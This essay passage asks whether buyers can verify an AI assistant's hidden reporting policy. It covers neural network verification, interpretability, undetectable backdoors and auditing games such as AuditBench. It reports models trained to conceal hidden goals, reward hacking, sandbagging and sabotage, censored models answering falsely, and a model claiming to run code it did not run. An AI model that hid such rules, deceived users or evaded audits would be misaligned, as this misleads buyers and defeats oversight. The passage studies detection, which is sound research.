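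Publication may be unnecessary because cryptography can provide some of the same assurance. The seller can publish a cryptographic commitment to its program, which hides the program but lets anyone confirm later that the seller has not replaced it. The seller also publishes commitments to the input and the resulting message. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, can then show that the hidden program turned the hidden input into that message.

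This would show the buyer that the policy is fixed and that the message came from it, but not what the policy is. On its own, it would leave a one-time buyer no better off than cheap talk would. But Kroll and colleagues note that zero-knowledge proofs can also establish properties of a hidden rule. The buyer needs to know only that the seller's program recommends at most 3/7 of bad products, given a fair draw of r, so the seller could prove that and keep everything else secret. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be too inefficient for some uses.

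### Code that calls a neural network

Kroll and colleagues consider machine learning particularly unsuited to source code review, because the code shows how the system learned but not the rule it learned. An assistant built on a neural network might look like this:

```
def report(product):
    text = describe(product)
    return model(text)
```

A buyer can read how the program describes the product and confirm, for instance, that the description omits the seller's profit margin. But how often the assistant recommends bad products depends on what the model computes when the program calls it.

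Ordinary code around the call can still guarantee some properties of the result. For example, the seller could add a counter that stops the assistant from recommending more than 60% of products, whatever the network outputs. As shown earlier, this limit can be enough if the seller earns the same from every sale, but not if it earns more from bad products.

The social network X has published code of this type. Its "For You" feed ranks posts instead of reporting on them, but users who want to know why they see certain posts face much the same problem as the buyer. In 2023, when it was still called Twitter, the company released a formula that multiplied the predicted chance of each reaction to a post by a number that set how much the reaction counted, then added up the results. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that the company had already updated the file of multipliers once since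 its release.

The older system's code has about 615,000 lines. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists its "dead-ends", places where the running code relies on a setting, service, model or data source that the company did not publish. The missing parts include language-model prompts and many of the numbers that determine what users see.

X released the code of a new system in January 2026. X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised monthly updates, according to PPC Land. In the notes to its May release, X (2026) says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, now takes what a user has liked, shared or replied to and predicts the probability of 15 reactions to each post, from liking it to blocking its author. The code multiplies each probability by a number, which is negative for reactions such as blocking,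 and adds up the results.

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that on 13 August X added the multipliers it actually uses, along with the code that filters posts, and that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a copied link, and another has chances of 5% and 0.5%. If a like counts as 1, the first post gets 0.10 + 40 × 0.001 = 0.14 points from these reactions and the second gets 0.05 + 40 × 0.005 = 0.25. A reader can now do this sum, but the four probabilities come from the network.

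A reader can learn some facts about the network itself from the code. X designed it so that posts ranked together cannot influence each other's predictions, and a reader can confirm this from the architecture without interpreting the weights. This design rules out the effect described earlier, in which grading items together changed a model's verdicts. However, a later step in X's code does lower the scores of repeated posts by the same author.

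Any bias in the network is harder to find. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the media researcher Gregor Wiedemann argues that the new code is less transparent than it seems. He says earlier versions openly showed a preference for Musk's posts, whereas any bias would now be built into a network trained on what attracts attention. The August release supplied the multipliers that were missing when Wiedemann wrote in January, but they do not show which posts the network predicts people will react to.

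X's May release also included a trained network that anyone can run, but it is a two-layer "mini" version, so its predictions may differ from those of the full-sized one. In July, Musk promised to publish all of X's code and to invite outsiders to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). If the check succeeded, users would know that the published code produces their feeds. Someone would still have to analyse the network's weights or run it on many posts to learn which posts it favours.

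## Can the reporting policy be computed from a neural network's weights?

A neural network's weights, architecture and settings determine the probability of "recommended" for any description. But perhaps nobody can read the resulting policy from the weights.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes two tiny example networks with the same shape. Each takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, passes them through three hidden units and returns one number. Each hidden unit is a ReLU, a common type that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

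In one network, three units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), and the output is the first plus the second minus the third. The second minus the third always equals x₂, and the first adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger and zero otherwise. The network therefore returns the larger of its two inputs, and anyone can work this out from the weights.

The other network has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so it too seems to return roughly the larger input. But if both inputs are −5, all three units output 0 and the network returns 0.07, a constant that it adds at the end. The weights determine this output, but it could not have been predicted from the first three trials.

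### Listing every input

A buyer could in principle run a language model on every possible input and write down the probability of each message, so Rice's theorem does not prevent the policy from being computed. But there are far too many inputs. With 100,000 possible tokens in each of 1,000 positions, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, of them. A computer that had checked a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that any method that only runs the model, and must be certain that a property holds for every input, may have to try them all. It concludes that practical verification needs inputs with a restricted structure.

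A seller could provide such a structure. Suppose the assistant reads a form with 12 yes-or-no test results instead of free text. There are only 4,096 possible forms, so a buyer could run the model on each one and list all of P, the part of the policy that turns inputs into messages. If each entry could take ten values, there would be 10¹² forms, and checking 1,000 a second would take about 32 years. Adding even one free-text field would also make listing all of P impractical.

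The buyer does not need the whole list, though, only the rates at which the assistant recommends good and bad products.

### Proving that an output stays within bounds

Formal verification of a neural network starts with the network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. A solver then tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it does not. The set can be infinite, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph.

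Bollig's readable network illustrates how solvers work. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the solver must prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. It first bounds each unit separately. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂) are each at most 1, and ReLU(−x₂) is 0, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the condition, because the first two units cannot both reach 1 at once.

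The solver then splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the first unit outputs x₁ − x₂, so the network returns x₁, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first unit outputs 0 and the network returns x₂, which is also at most 1. The condition holds in both cases, so it always holds. This method is called branch and bound.

The analysis is difficult because there can be so many cases to check. For any given combination of units that are on (outputting a positive number) and off, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to analyse. But three units can have up to 8 such combinations, and 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. With good bounds, a solver can rule out most of these without examining them, but nobody can guarantee that this will always work.

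Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. No such method is known. Bollig presents a proof that turns 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a question about a network. The puzzle is to determine whether variables can be set to true or false so that all k clauses, such as "A or B or C", are true.

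1. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 0 if A, B and C are all false, and 1 otherwise. If a clause contains "not C", replace c with 1 − c.
2. Build a network that adds up these expressions for all the clauses. Its output is the number of true clauses.
3. Add units whose outputs reveal whether every input is exactly 0 or 1.
4. Ask whether any permitted input makes the network output k. The answer is yes if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

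Transformers can be even harder to analyse. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether a transformer encoder, which processes a whole text at once, accepts at least one input. No algorithm can always answer this question for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. An algorithm does exist if the encoder calculates with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do, but in some settings the problem is still NEXPTIME-hard, which makes it provably harder than any NP-complete problem.

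These results describe the worst case, and solvers often do much better. The field's annual competition tests them on standard problems with time limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108.

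| Network | Number of weights | What the solver had to prove or refute | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | The label is right throughout a region containing a sentence's paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turning advice meets set conditions over a range of flight data | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel | 123 of 200 |
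| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to one pixel, several or all of them | 18 of 18 |

The winner did better on a network with 138 million weights than on transformers with fewer than 80,000, so size is not the only obstacle. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the test's designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, so the test could not reliably detect a tool that reported proofs of false statements.

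The sentence classifiers are the closest of these to a reporting assistant, but a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies those numbers. Even for that network, the winner found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 cases.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. One set of competition problems used image classifiers trained this way. One classifier labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would keep the right label if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. A version of the same network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 labelled only 57.2% correctly. A seller who wants buyers to be able to verify an assistant may therefore have to make it less accurate.

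The rounding problem described earlier also affects verification, because many solvers assume exact arithmetic while the running network rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the boundary may appear or disappear depending on how the software does the calculation. A seller operating just below the 3/7 limit would have little margin for such differences.

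### Why truthfulness is hard to specify

To use a solver, the buyer must state the condition mathematically. This is easy for "the label does not change when each pixel changes by at most 1/255" but not for "the assistant reports truthfully". Bollig makes a similar point about an image classifier for animals. Writing down exactly which arrays of pixels show a dog would be extremely hard, and anyone who could do it would probably not need the network.

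For the seller's assistant, "recommended" is easy to recognise, but the input may not contain the product's quality. A good product and a bad one can have identical descriptions, for example if both passed the same test. The solver then cannot determine whether the verdict is true from a condition on the text and the verdict alone. It would also need a model of how good and bad products lead to descriptions (K in the earlier formula), which the weights do not contain.

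The buyer can still state some useful conditions, such as that the verdict must not change if only the seller's profit margin changes. Bollig gives a similar condition for loans, where the decision must not depend on gender or ethnicity. Another condition is that a better test score must never turn "recommended" into "not recommended". Some competition problems include conditions of this type. These two conditions would expose certain kinds of bias, but an assistant could satisfy both and still recommend 45% of bad products.

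Another approach is to replace the vague property with a program that checks each reply. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. In one of their tests, a reply counts as toxic if a particular classifier gives it, or any opening part of it, a toxicity score of at least 0.5. The guarantees from that test therefore depend on how accurately the classifier identifies toxic text.

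### Bounding the probability of a verdict

If the assistant's whole reply is a single token, the buyer can run the network once and read off the probability of "recommended" for that description. An assistant that writes a paragraph before its verdict is harder to analyse, because an enormous number of different paragraphs could lead to the same verdict.

BEAVER computes bounds on such a probability for one prompt at a time. It builds a tree of possible replies and keeps extending the most likely unfinished one. The checking program classifies each completed reply. Suppose replies ending in "recommended" have a total probability of 38%, those ending in "not recommended" have 50%, and unfinished replies have the remaining 12%. The probability of a recommendation is then between 38% and 50% (38% plus the unfinished 12%). The bounds are certain at every stage, and more computation narrows them.

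Wadhwa and colleagues tested the method on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion weights, far larger than any network in the verification competition. Each prompt took about two minutes, and replies had at most 32 tokens. In the toxicity test, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of an acceptable reply from Qwen3-4B averaged 68.4% and 90.8%. A rival method drew replies at random and stopped early if it could classify the prompt as safe or risky. Its bounds averaged 65.4% and 99.7%.

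A gap of 22 points would usually be too wide for the buyer, who may need to distinguish 40% from 45%. The bounds would be tighter for a reply that is almost always the same and looser for longer, more varied replies. The guarantee also covers only the prompts tested and only sampling at temperature 1. BEAVER needs the model's full output probabilities, which open weights provide, but it gets them by running the network, not by deducing anything from the weights.

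### Reading part of the network

Interpretability researchers try to understand how a network represents and uses information. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a mention of a refund or an angry tone. They also look for circuits, in which some features influence others and eventually the output. They can test a proposed circuit by changing one of its features and checking whether the output changes as expected.

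The buyer could learn something useful from this without learning the whole policy. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that responds to the seller's brand name, and strengthening that feature makes "recommended" more likely. The buyer then knows that the assistant favours the brand, but not how many bad products it recommends as a result.

Explanations of large models have been incomplete. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers diagrammed how features led Claude 3.5 Haiku to particular answers, and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each diagram explains one answer to one prompt, whereas a reporting policy covers every product the assistant might assess.

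The running example shows how complete an explanation would have to be. Suppose an explanation implies that the assistant recommends 40% of bad products. If it predicts the wrong verdict for a share e of bad products, the true rate could be as high as 40% + e. The buyer can safely follow recommendations only if the true rate is at most 3/7, or about 42.9%, so the explanation must predict the verdict correctly for more than 97% of bad products. An explanation that was right for 90% of them would be an impressive scientific result, but the true rate could then be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

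Researchers also train language models to describe another model's internal activity in words. These descriptions are easier to read than lists of features. But they come from a second neural network, which can make mistakes, so the buyer would need to know how well the descriptions predict the assistant's verdicts.

According to Levine, even the engineers who design AI systems often cannot understand a model's thought process except by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. Levine adds that newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down. A chain of thought is also an output of the model rather than a reading of its weights, and the final answer may not follow from it.

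Wadhwa and colleagues measured how often the answer departs from the reasoning. They collected 50 chains of thought for each of 10 prompts per task from two open-weight reasoning models, then used BEAVER to analyse the answers that could follow each chain. In one task, the models completed computer code. Among chains whose draft code passed a security check, the final answer had more than a 10% chance of failing it in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. In the toxicity task, among chains in which the model decided to refuse, the corresponding figures were 5.8% and 3.0%. So how far a reader can trust the written reasoning depends heavily on the task.

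### Estimating the average without running the network

The buyer mainly wants to know how often the assistant recommends bad products, which is an average. People usually estimate such averages by trying many inputs. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is looking for ways to calculate them from the weights instead.

If the input to a single ReLU unit follows a standard normal distribution, a formula gives the unit's average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, without any sampling. Estimating this average by sampling, with a typical error of 0.001, would take about 340,000 random inputs.

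A network with several layers is harder, because the units' outputs no longer follow a bell curve and are related to one another. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start with a description of the input distribution and update it layer by layer. The simplest description consists mainly of averages. More detailed ones add how the units vary together and how far their joint distribution departs from a bell curve. After the last layer, the description includes an estimate of the average output.

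They tested this on networks with 256 units per layer and random weights. To match the method's accuracy, sampling would have needed about 1,000 times as much computation with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 times as much with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. They also proved that, for any fixed depth and a suitably small target error, the method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough. The proof covers a class of simple units that does not include ReLU, although they expect the result to extend to it.

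The advantage is greatest for rare events. The 2024 paper *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* explains why with the example of a network that behaves catastrophically on so few inputs that random testing would never find one. In the 2026 experiments, computation equivalent to about 5,700 samples was enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many random samples would have only about a 1% chance of including even one such event.

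Rare behaviour can matter to the buyer because the seller chooses the inputs. If the assistant recommends any product described with a certain phrase, and that phrase appears in one ordinary description in a million, it would barely affect the assistant's average behaviour over ordinary descriptions. But the seller can add the phrase to the description of every bad product.

The method is not yet usable on a real assistant. Its guarantees apply to networks with random weights, and training makes weights far from random. Using the method's estimates to train a small network worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the network became less random as it learned. The method also requires inputs whose distribution can be written as a formula, and no such formula exists for product descriptions.

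Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect that extending the method to trained networks will require information about how training produced the weights. They conjecture that, with this information, reasoning from the weights can match any other way of estimating an average. If they are right, people could learn more about the policy of a fully open model than about that of an open-weight model, because the developer of a fully open model also publishes the training data and code.

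### A cryptographic limit on inspection

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of neural network can hide behaviour in them that no efficient inspection of the weights will detect. The buyer therefore has no fast inspection method that is certain to catch every dishonest seller.

The theorem concerns networks that someone has deliberately built to hide something. It does not show that ordinary training produces undetectable behaviour, that any existing model contains it, or that all hidden behaviour is undetectable. A seller who hides a rule less carefully may well leave traces that an inspector can find.

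The theorem should worry a buyer more if the seller trained the model. The seller would then have had both a motive to hide a rule in its own favour and control over the weights, so an inspection that finds nothing is weaker evidence. An independent developer would have had little reason to hide such a rule. A proof that the assistant meets a stated condition for every permitted input would hold whoever trained the model, because it would cover hidden rules too. The form with 12 yes-or-no answers allows such a proof, because the buyer can check all 4,096 cases.

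## How well do auditors who hold the weights find a hidden reporting rule?

Suppose the seller has trained the assistant to judge most products fairly but to recommend almost all of the seller's own-brand products. Nobody can yet deduce such a rule from the weights of a large model, but an investigator might find it by experimenting. Researchers measure how often this works by running auditing games. One group trains a model to behave in a particular way in certain circumstances, and usually trains it not to mention the behaviour when asked. A second group receives the model and tries to work out the rule.

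Auditors' chances of finding a hidden reporting rule depend partly on their access to the model. Auditors with black-box access can only send the model text and read its replies. Those with white-box access can also examine or change its internal activity, which requires the weights.

### The 2025 hidden-objectives exercise

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers ran a game in which the hidden rule was a general goal. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores replies roughly as human raters would. The researchers trained a language model to exploit reward models' mistakes and conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams of human auditors discovered the goal.

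Anthropic later gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent succeeded 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many copies raised the rate to 42%. Four copies would have been enough to reach 42% if each had an independent 13% chance and pooling never lost a correct answer. Additional auditors may therefore add less than their number suggests, perhaps because they fixate on the same wrong ideas. Even the 42% may be too high, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game.

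The interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. The developer of an open-weight model may not publish that data, so auditors may have to work without it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave agents a tool that describes a network's internal activity in words. These agents found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without the training data.

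Auditors may also find parts of a rule but miss what connects them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. They tested it on a replica of the 2025 model, which had 52 known behaviours. The model described 16 of them with the extra weights and 2 without, but it never mentioned the goal of earning high reward scores. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent suspected that a model recommended bottled water too often and then confirmed it. A buyer who learned only this would know about the bottled water but not which other products the model favoured.

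### AuditBench

One model is too few to show how well auditing works in general. AuditBench has 56 models, all based on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours resemble rules that a dishonest seller might want. One is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Others are a subtle bias towards self-promotion and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

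Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models readily described their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method used replies rewritten to remove any admission, and the stronger method also penalised the original admissions. The four combinations of training methods produced 56 models in total.

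The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model it was auditing and set that model's system prompt, and in most versions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens of investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

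| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text with no chat format, in large batches | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, in large batches | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, in large batches | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, without batches | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
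| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, a second language model wrote up to 100 different inputs and returned all the results to the agent. This made a large difference, because the agent used the tools poorly when it had to write the inputs itself. In two thirds of the runs where it could have tried raw text, it never did.

The training method mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder concealment training. On models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A buyer would probably face something closer to the second, harder case, because a seller who wants particular verdicts would most naturally train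 the assistant on examples of them and would have a strong reason to conceal it.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in only 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat. It did so in 8 runs with a tool that lists the features active inside the network, because those features related to regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 15 runs when it wrote the start of the model's reply in batches.

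No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. The agent found that rule by having the model write users' messages. Some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to check how the model treated staff of different AI companies. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools can reveal relevant evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. For example, a model adjusted to be more honest often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Another model hid that it wrote code to pass specific tests without solving the problem. The feature tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the rule.

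A stronger agent would probably do better, and models released since Haiku 4.5 are much more capable. But the researchers warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because each received narrow training in one chosen behaviour. Unwanted behaviour that arises from a model's main training may be more diffuse.

### Innocent models and overt sabotage

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often auditors would wrongly flag a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five models, two that deliberately underperformed on certain tests and three that did not. A team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners could examine the models' internal activity and spent up to 160 person-hours on them. It classified one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three that did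 not deliberately underperform. When it was also allowed to train the models, with up to 80 more person-hours, it classified two correctly.

Auditors do much better when nobody has trained the model to conceal its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly. A human working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two innocent models. These auditing games are small, but together they suggest that an audit is much less likely to catch a seller who has trained the model to hide its reporting rule.

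### What do the weights add?

The tools that did best in AuditBench were black-box tools, which don't look inside the network, but the best one's 22.5-point advantage over ordinary chat may still depend on having the weights. Every agent had ordinary chat access, which is about what most commercial interfaces offer, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. An outsider may not be able to make a hosted model continue raw text or write the user's messages. Someone who runs downloaded weights can always do both, because they control the exact text that enters the network.

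White-box tools are also improving. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a 2026 paper, describes a better way to adjust a model's internal activity towards honesty. On AuditBench's two groups of document-trained models, an agent with this tool found the behaviour about 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 35% to 39% with the benchmark's own honesty tool. The best black-box tool did about as well, at 82.6% and 86.6%. However, the document-trained models are the easier half of the benchmark.

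Shenoy and colleagues report that an agent using their extra weights had a 59% success rate across all 56 models. This is about the same as the best black-box tool's 58.0%, although the figures are not exactly comparable because Sheshadri and colleagues have since revised their benchmark. Once someone has trained the extra weights for a base model, they can quickly apply them to any version a seller has customised, which helps when auditing many similar assistants. The method works less well on behaviours already in the base model. In tests of two such behaviours, the model described them in 8% and 10% of replies, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the behaviour afterwards.

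Access to a model's internals does not always help auditors, even with good tools. In one Anthropic test, AI predictors judged whether a particular change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Those that could read the model's internal activity did no better than one that saw only the transcript.

### Testing a suspicion by training the model

An auditor who holds the weights can also train a copy of the model and see how quickly it learns a suspected behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They train the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour and let only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. If the model already shows the behaviour in some hidden circumstances, it should need less training to show it everywhere.

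The share has to be small enough that the model can't learn the behaviour from scratch, but large enough that it can learn something. In most of the experiments, a share between 3% and 25% was suitable. The researchers measure the effect by dividing the model's score for the behaviour after limited training by its score after training without the limit. They compare this ratio with the ratio for a model that lacks the behaviour, or for behaviours the model is not known to have.

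The first test of the method used five small models, each of which misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its replies. One, for instance, failed to warn users about obvious dangers. Ten ways of provoking an admission could not distinguish these models from well-behaved versions, but training on 5% of the weights distinguished all five. In a harder test with no well-behaved versions for comparison, the method matched four of the five models to the right behaviour but failed on the one that left long tasks unfinished.

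The next test used 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller open-weight model. The researchers decided in advance that a model had to show its behaviour in more than 50% of replies to prompts designed to trigger it, and that this rate had to exceed the original Qwen model's by clearly more than 20 percentage points. Seven models met both conditions, and the method distinguished all seven from the original.

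The training examples did not have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, the researchers used 200 examples that dismissed safety checks and urged companies to release powerful AI quickly. The AuditBench experiments took about 72 hours on a specialised chip, so a well-funded consumer group could afford something similar.

The screening removed the weaker behaviours, which makes seven successes out of seven less impressive. The six excluded models included those that subtly promoted themselves or favoured Russia, which are among the closest to a biased product assistant. A seller's rule could easily fail the same screening. For example, if an assistant recommends 45% of the seller's own bad products and 40% of other sellers' bad products, the rate is below 50% and the gap is only 5 points, but that gap still matters to the buyer.

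The auditor also has to suspect the right behaviour before writing the examples. An auditor can test a buyer's suspicion that the assistant favours the seller's brand. But if the rule instead favours products with a certain phrase in their description, examples about the brand may reveal nothing. Even a positive result would not identify what triggers the rule. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

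### False answers on censored subjects

Researchers implanted the rules in these games. Open-weight models from Chinese developers have a reporting rule that nobody created for a test. Their training leads them to refuse questions on certain political subjects or answer them falsely. They sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so the information is in the network.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of getting truthful answers from these models. The researchers used 90 questions on 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They chose questions that one of the models, Qwen3-32B, answered especially badly, so the rates of false answers are higher than for typical questions on these subjects. An automated grader compared each reply with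 a list of facts and counted it as false if it contradicted any of them.

Two methods worked well without access to the network's internal activity. One showed the model 16 of its own truthful answers to unrelated questions before asking the question. The other dropped the chat format and had the model continue a text in which a censored AI avoids the question and an unbiased AI then answers it.

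| Model | False answers when asked normally | After 16 truthful answers | Continuing a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 36.6% | 20.7% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 45.4% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 37.6% | 13.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.8% | 31.0% | 13.8% |

GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, gave false answers 3.9% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 came close to that rate under the second method. No method removed all false answers from any censored model. Telling Qwen3-32B to be completely honest barely helped, and it still gave false answers 35.2% of the time.

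Some methods that need the weights also worked. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on examples of honesty about unrelated matters reduced its false answers from 45.4% to 37.0%. Over ten attempts at each question, the share of known facts that it gave correctly rose from 26% to 73%. The examples contained nothing about the censored subjects, so these facts must already have been in the network. The researchers didn't try such methods on the three largest models because their equipment couldn't handle them. Many outsiders would face the same limit, so publishing the weights of a very large model helps them less than it seems to.

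The censored models were also fairly good at spotting their own false answers when these were presented as another model's. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its untruthful replies and 8.3% of its truthful ones, while the smaller model flagged 95.5% and 29.0%. But when asked directly whether its last answer was inaccurate, the smaller model answered yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

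A buyer might use the same approach on the seller's assistant by presenting one of its own recommendations as another system's work and asking it for a second opinion. But Casademunt and colleagues already knew which subjects the models censored and what the true answers were. The buyer may not know which products the assistant favours, and would have little need for an assistant if those products' true quality were public.

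### Discoveries after release

Some patterns are discovered only after a model has been in use for months. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025. A year later, researchers reported that its largest version reliably produced expressions of apparent distress, which became noticeable only after several exchanges with a user. In July 2026, Transluce, a research group, published a catalogue of odd behaviours it found through large-scale automated searches for prompts. Some prompts led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, to report running code that it had not run.

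Kane and colleagues used both cases to test their training method on patterns that nobody had implanted for research. Their own test prompts had shown no sign of invented code runs in the Qwen model. After training on 5% of the trainable weights, its score for this behaviour was 64% of its score after training on all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that Transluce had searched for and not found. However, the method only confirmed a pattern that someone had already found.

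A late discovery is more useful when the weights are public, because anyone can check it on the same model that gave the earlier recommendations. But it comes too late for people who have already bought a bad product, and it may not protect later buyers, since the developer cannot correct copies that other people run.

### How much is outside scrutiny worth?

The main argument for openness is that buyers don't have to rely on the developer's own tests. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that open weights let independent researchers look for bugs, biases and "discrepancies between developer claims and actual behavior". They add that openness brings in more kinds of evaluators, including regulators and civil society groups. Concordia AI, a social enterprise, produced the document with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight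 models and so has an interest in the question.

The study of censored models supports the argument, since outsiders measured something the developers did not want to publicise. A wider pool of evaluators also helps buyers who would gain nothing by paying to read the seller's policy themselves, because researchers and regulators have other reasons to examine it and every buyer can use their findings.

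How much a clean audit by outside auditors should reassure a buyer depends on the auditors' success rate. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant has a hidden rule, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If auditors find a hidden rule with probability d when there is one, the chance that one is present after a clean audit is 0.2(1 − d) / [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8].

| Success rate taken from AuditBench | d | Chance of a hidden rule after a clean audit |
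|---|---|---|
| Hardest group of models, average of all tools | 22.2% | 16.3% |
| All models, ordinary chat only | 35.5% | 13.9% |
| All models, best black-box tool | 58.0% | 9.5% |
| Easiest group of models, best black-box tool | 86.6% | 3.2% |

If the seller has worked hard to conceal a rule, an audit that finds nothing should barely change the buyer's mind. Public weights allow many audits, but extra audits would not make the rule more likely to be found if they all missed it for the same reason.

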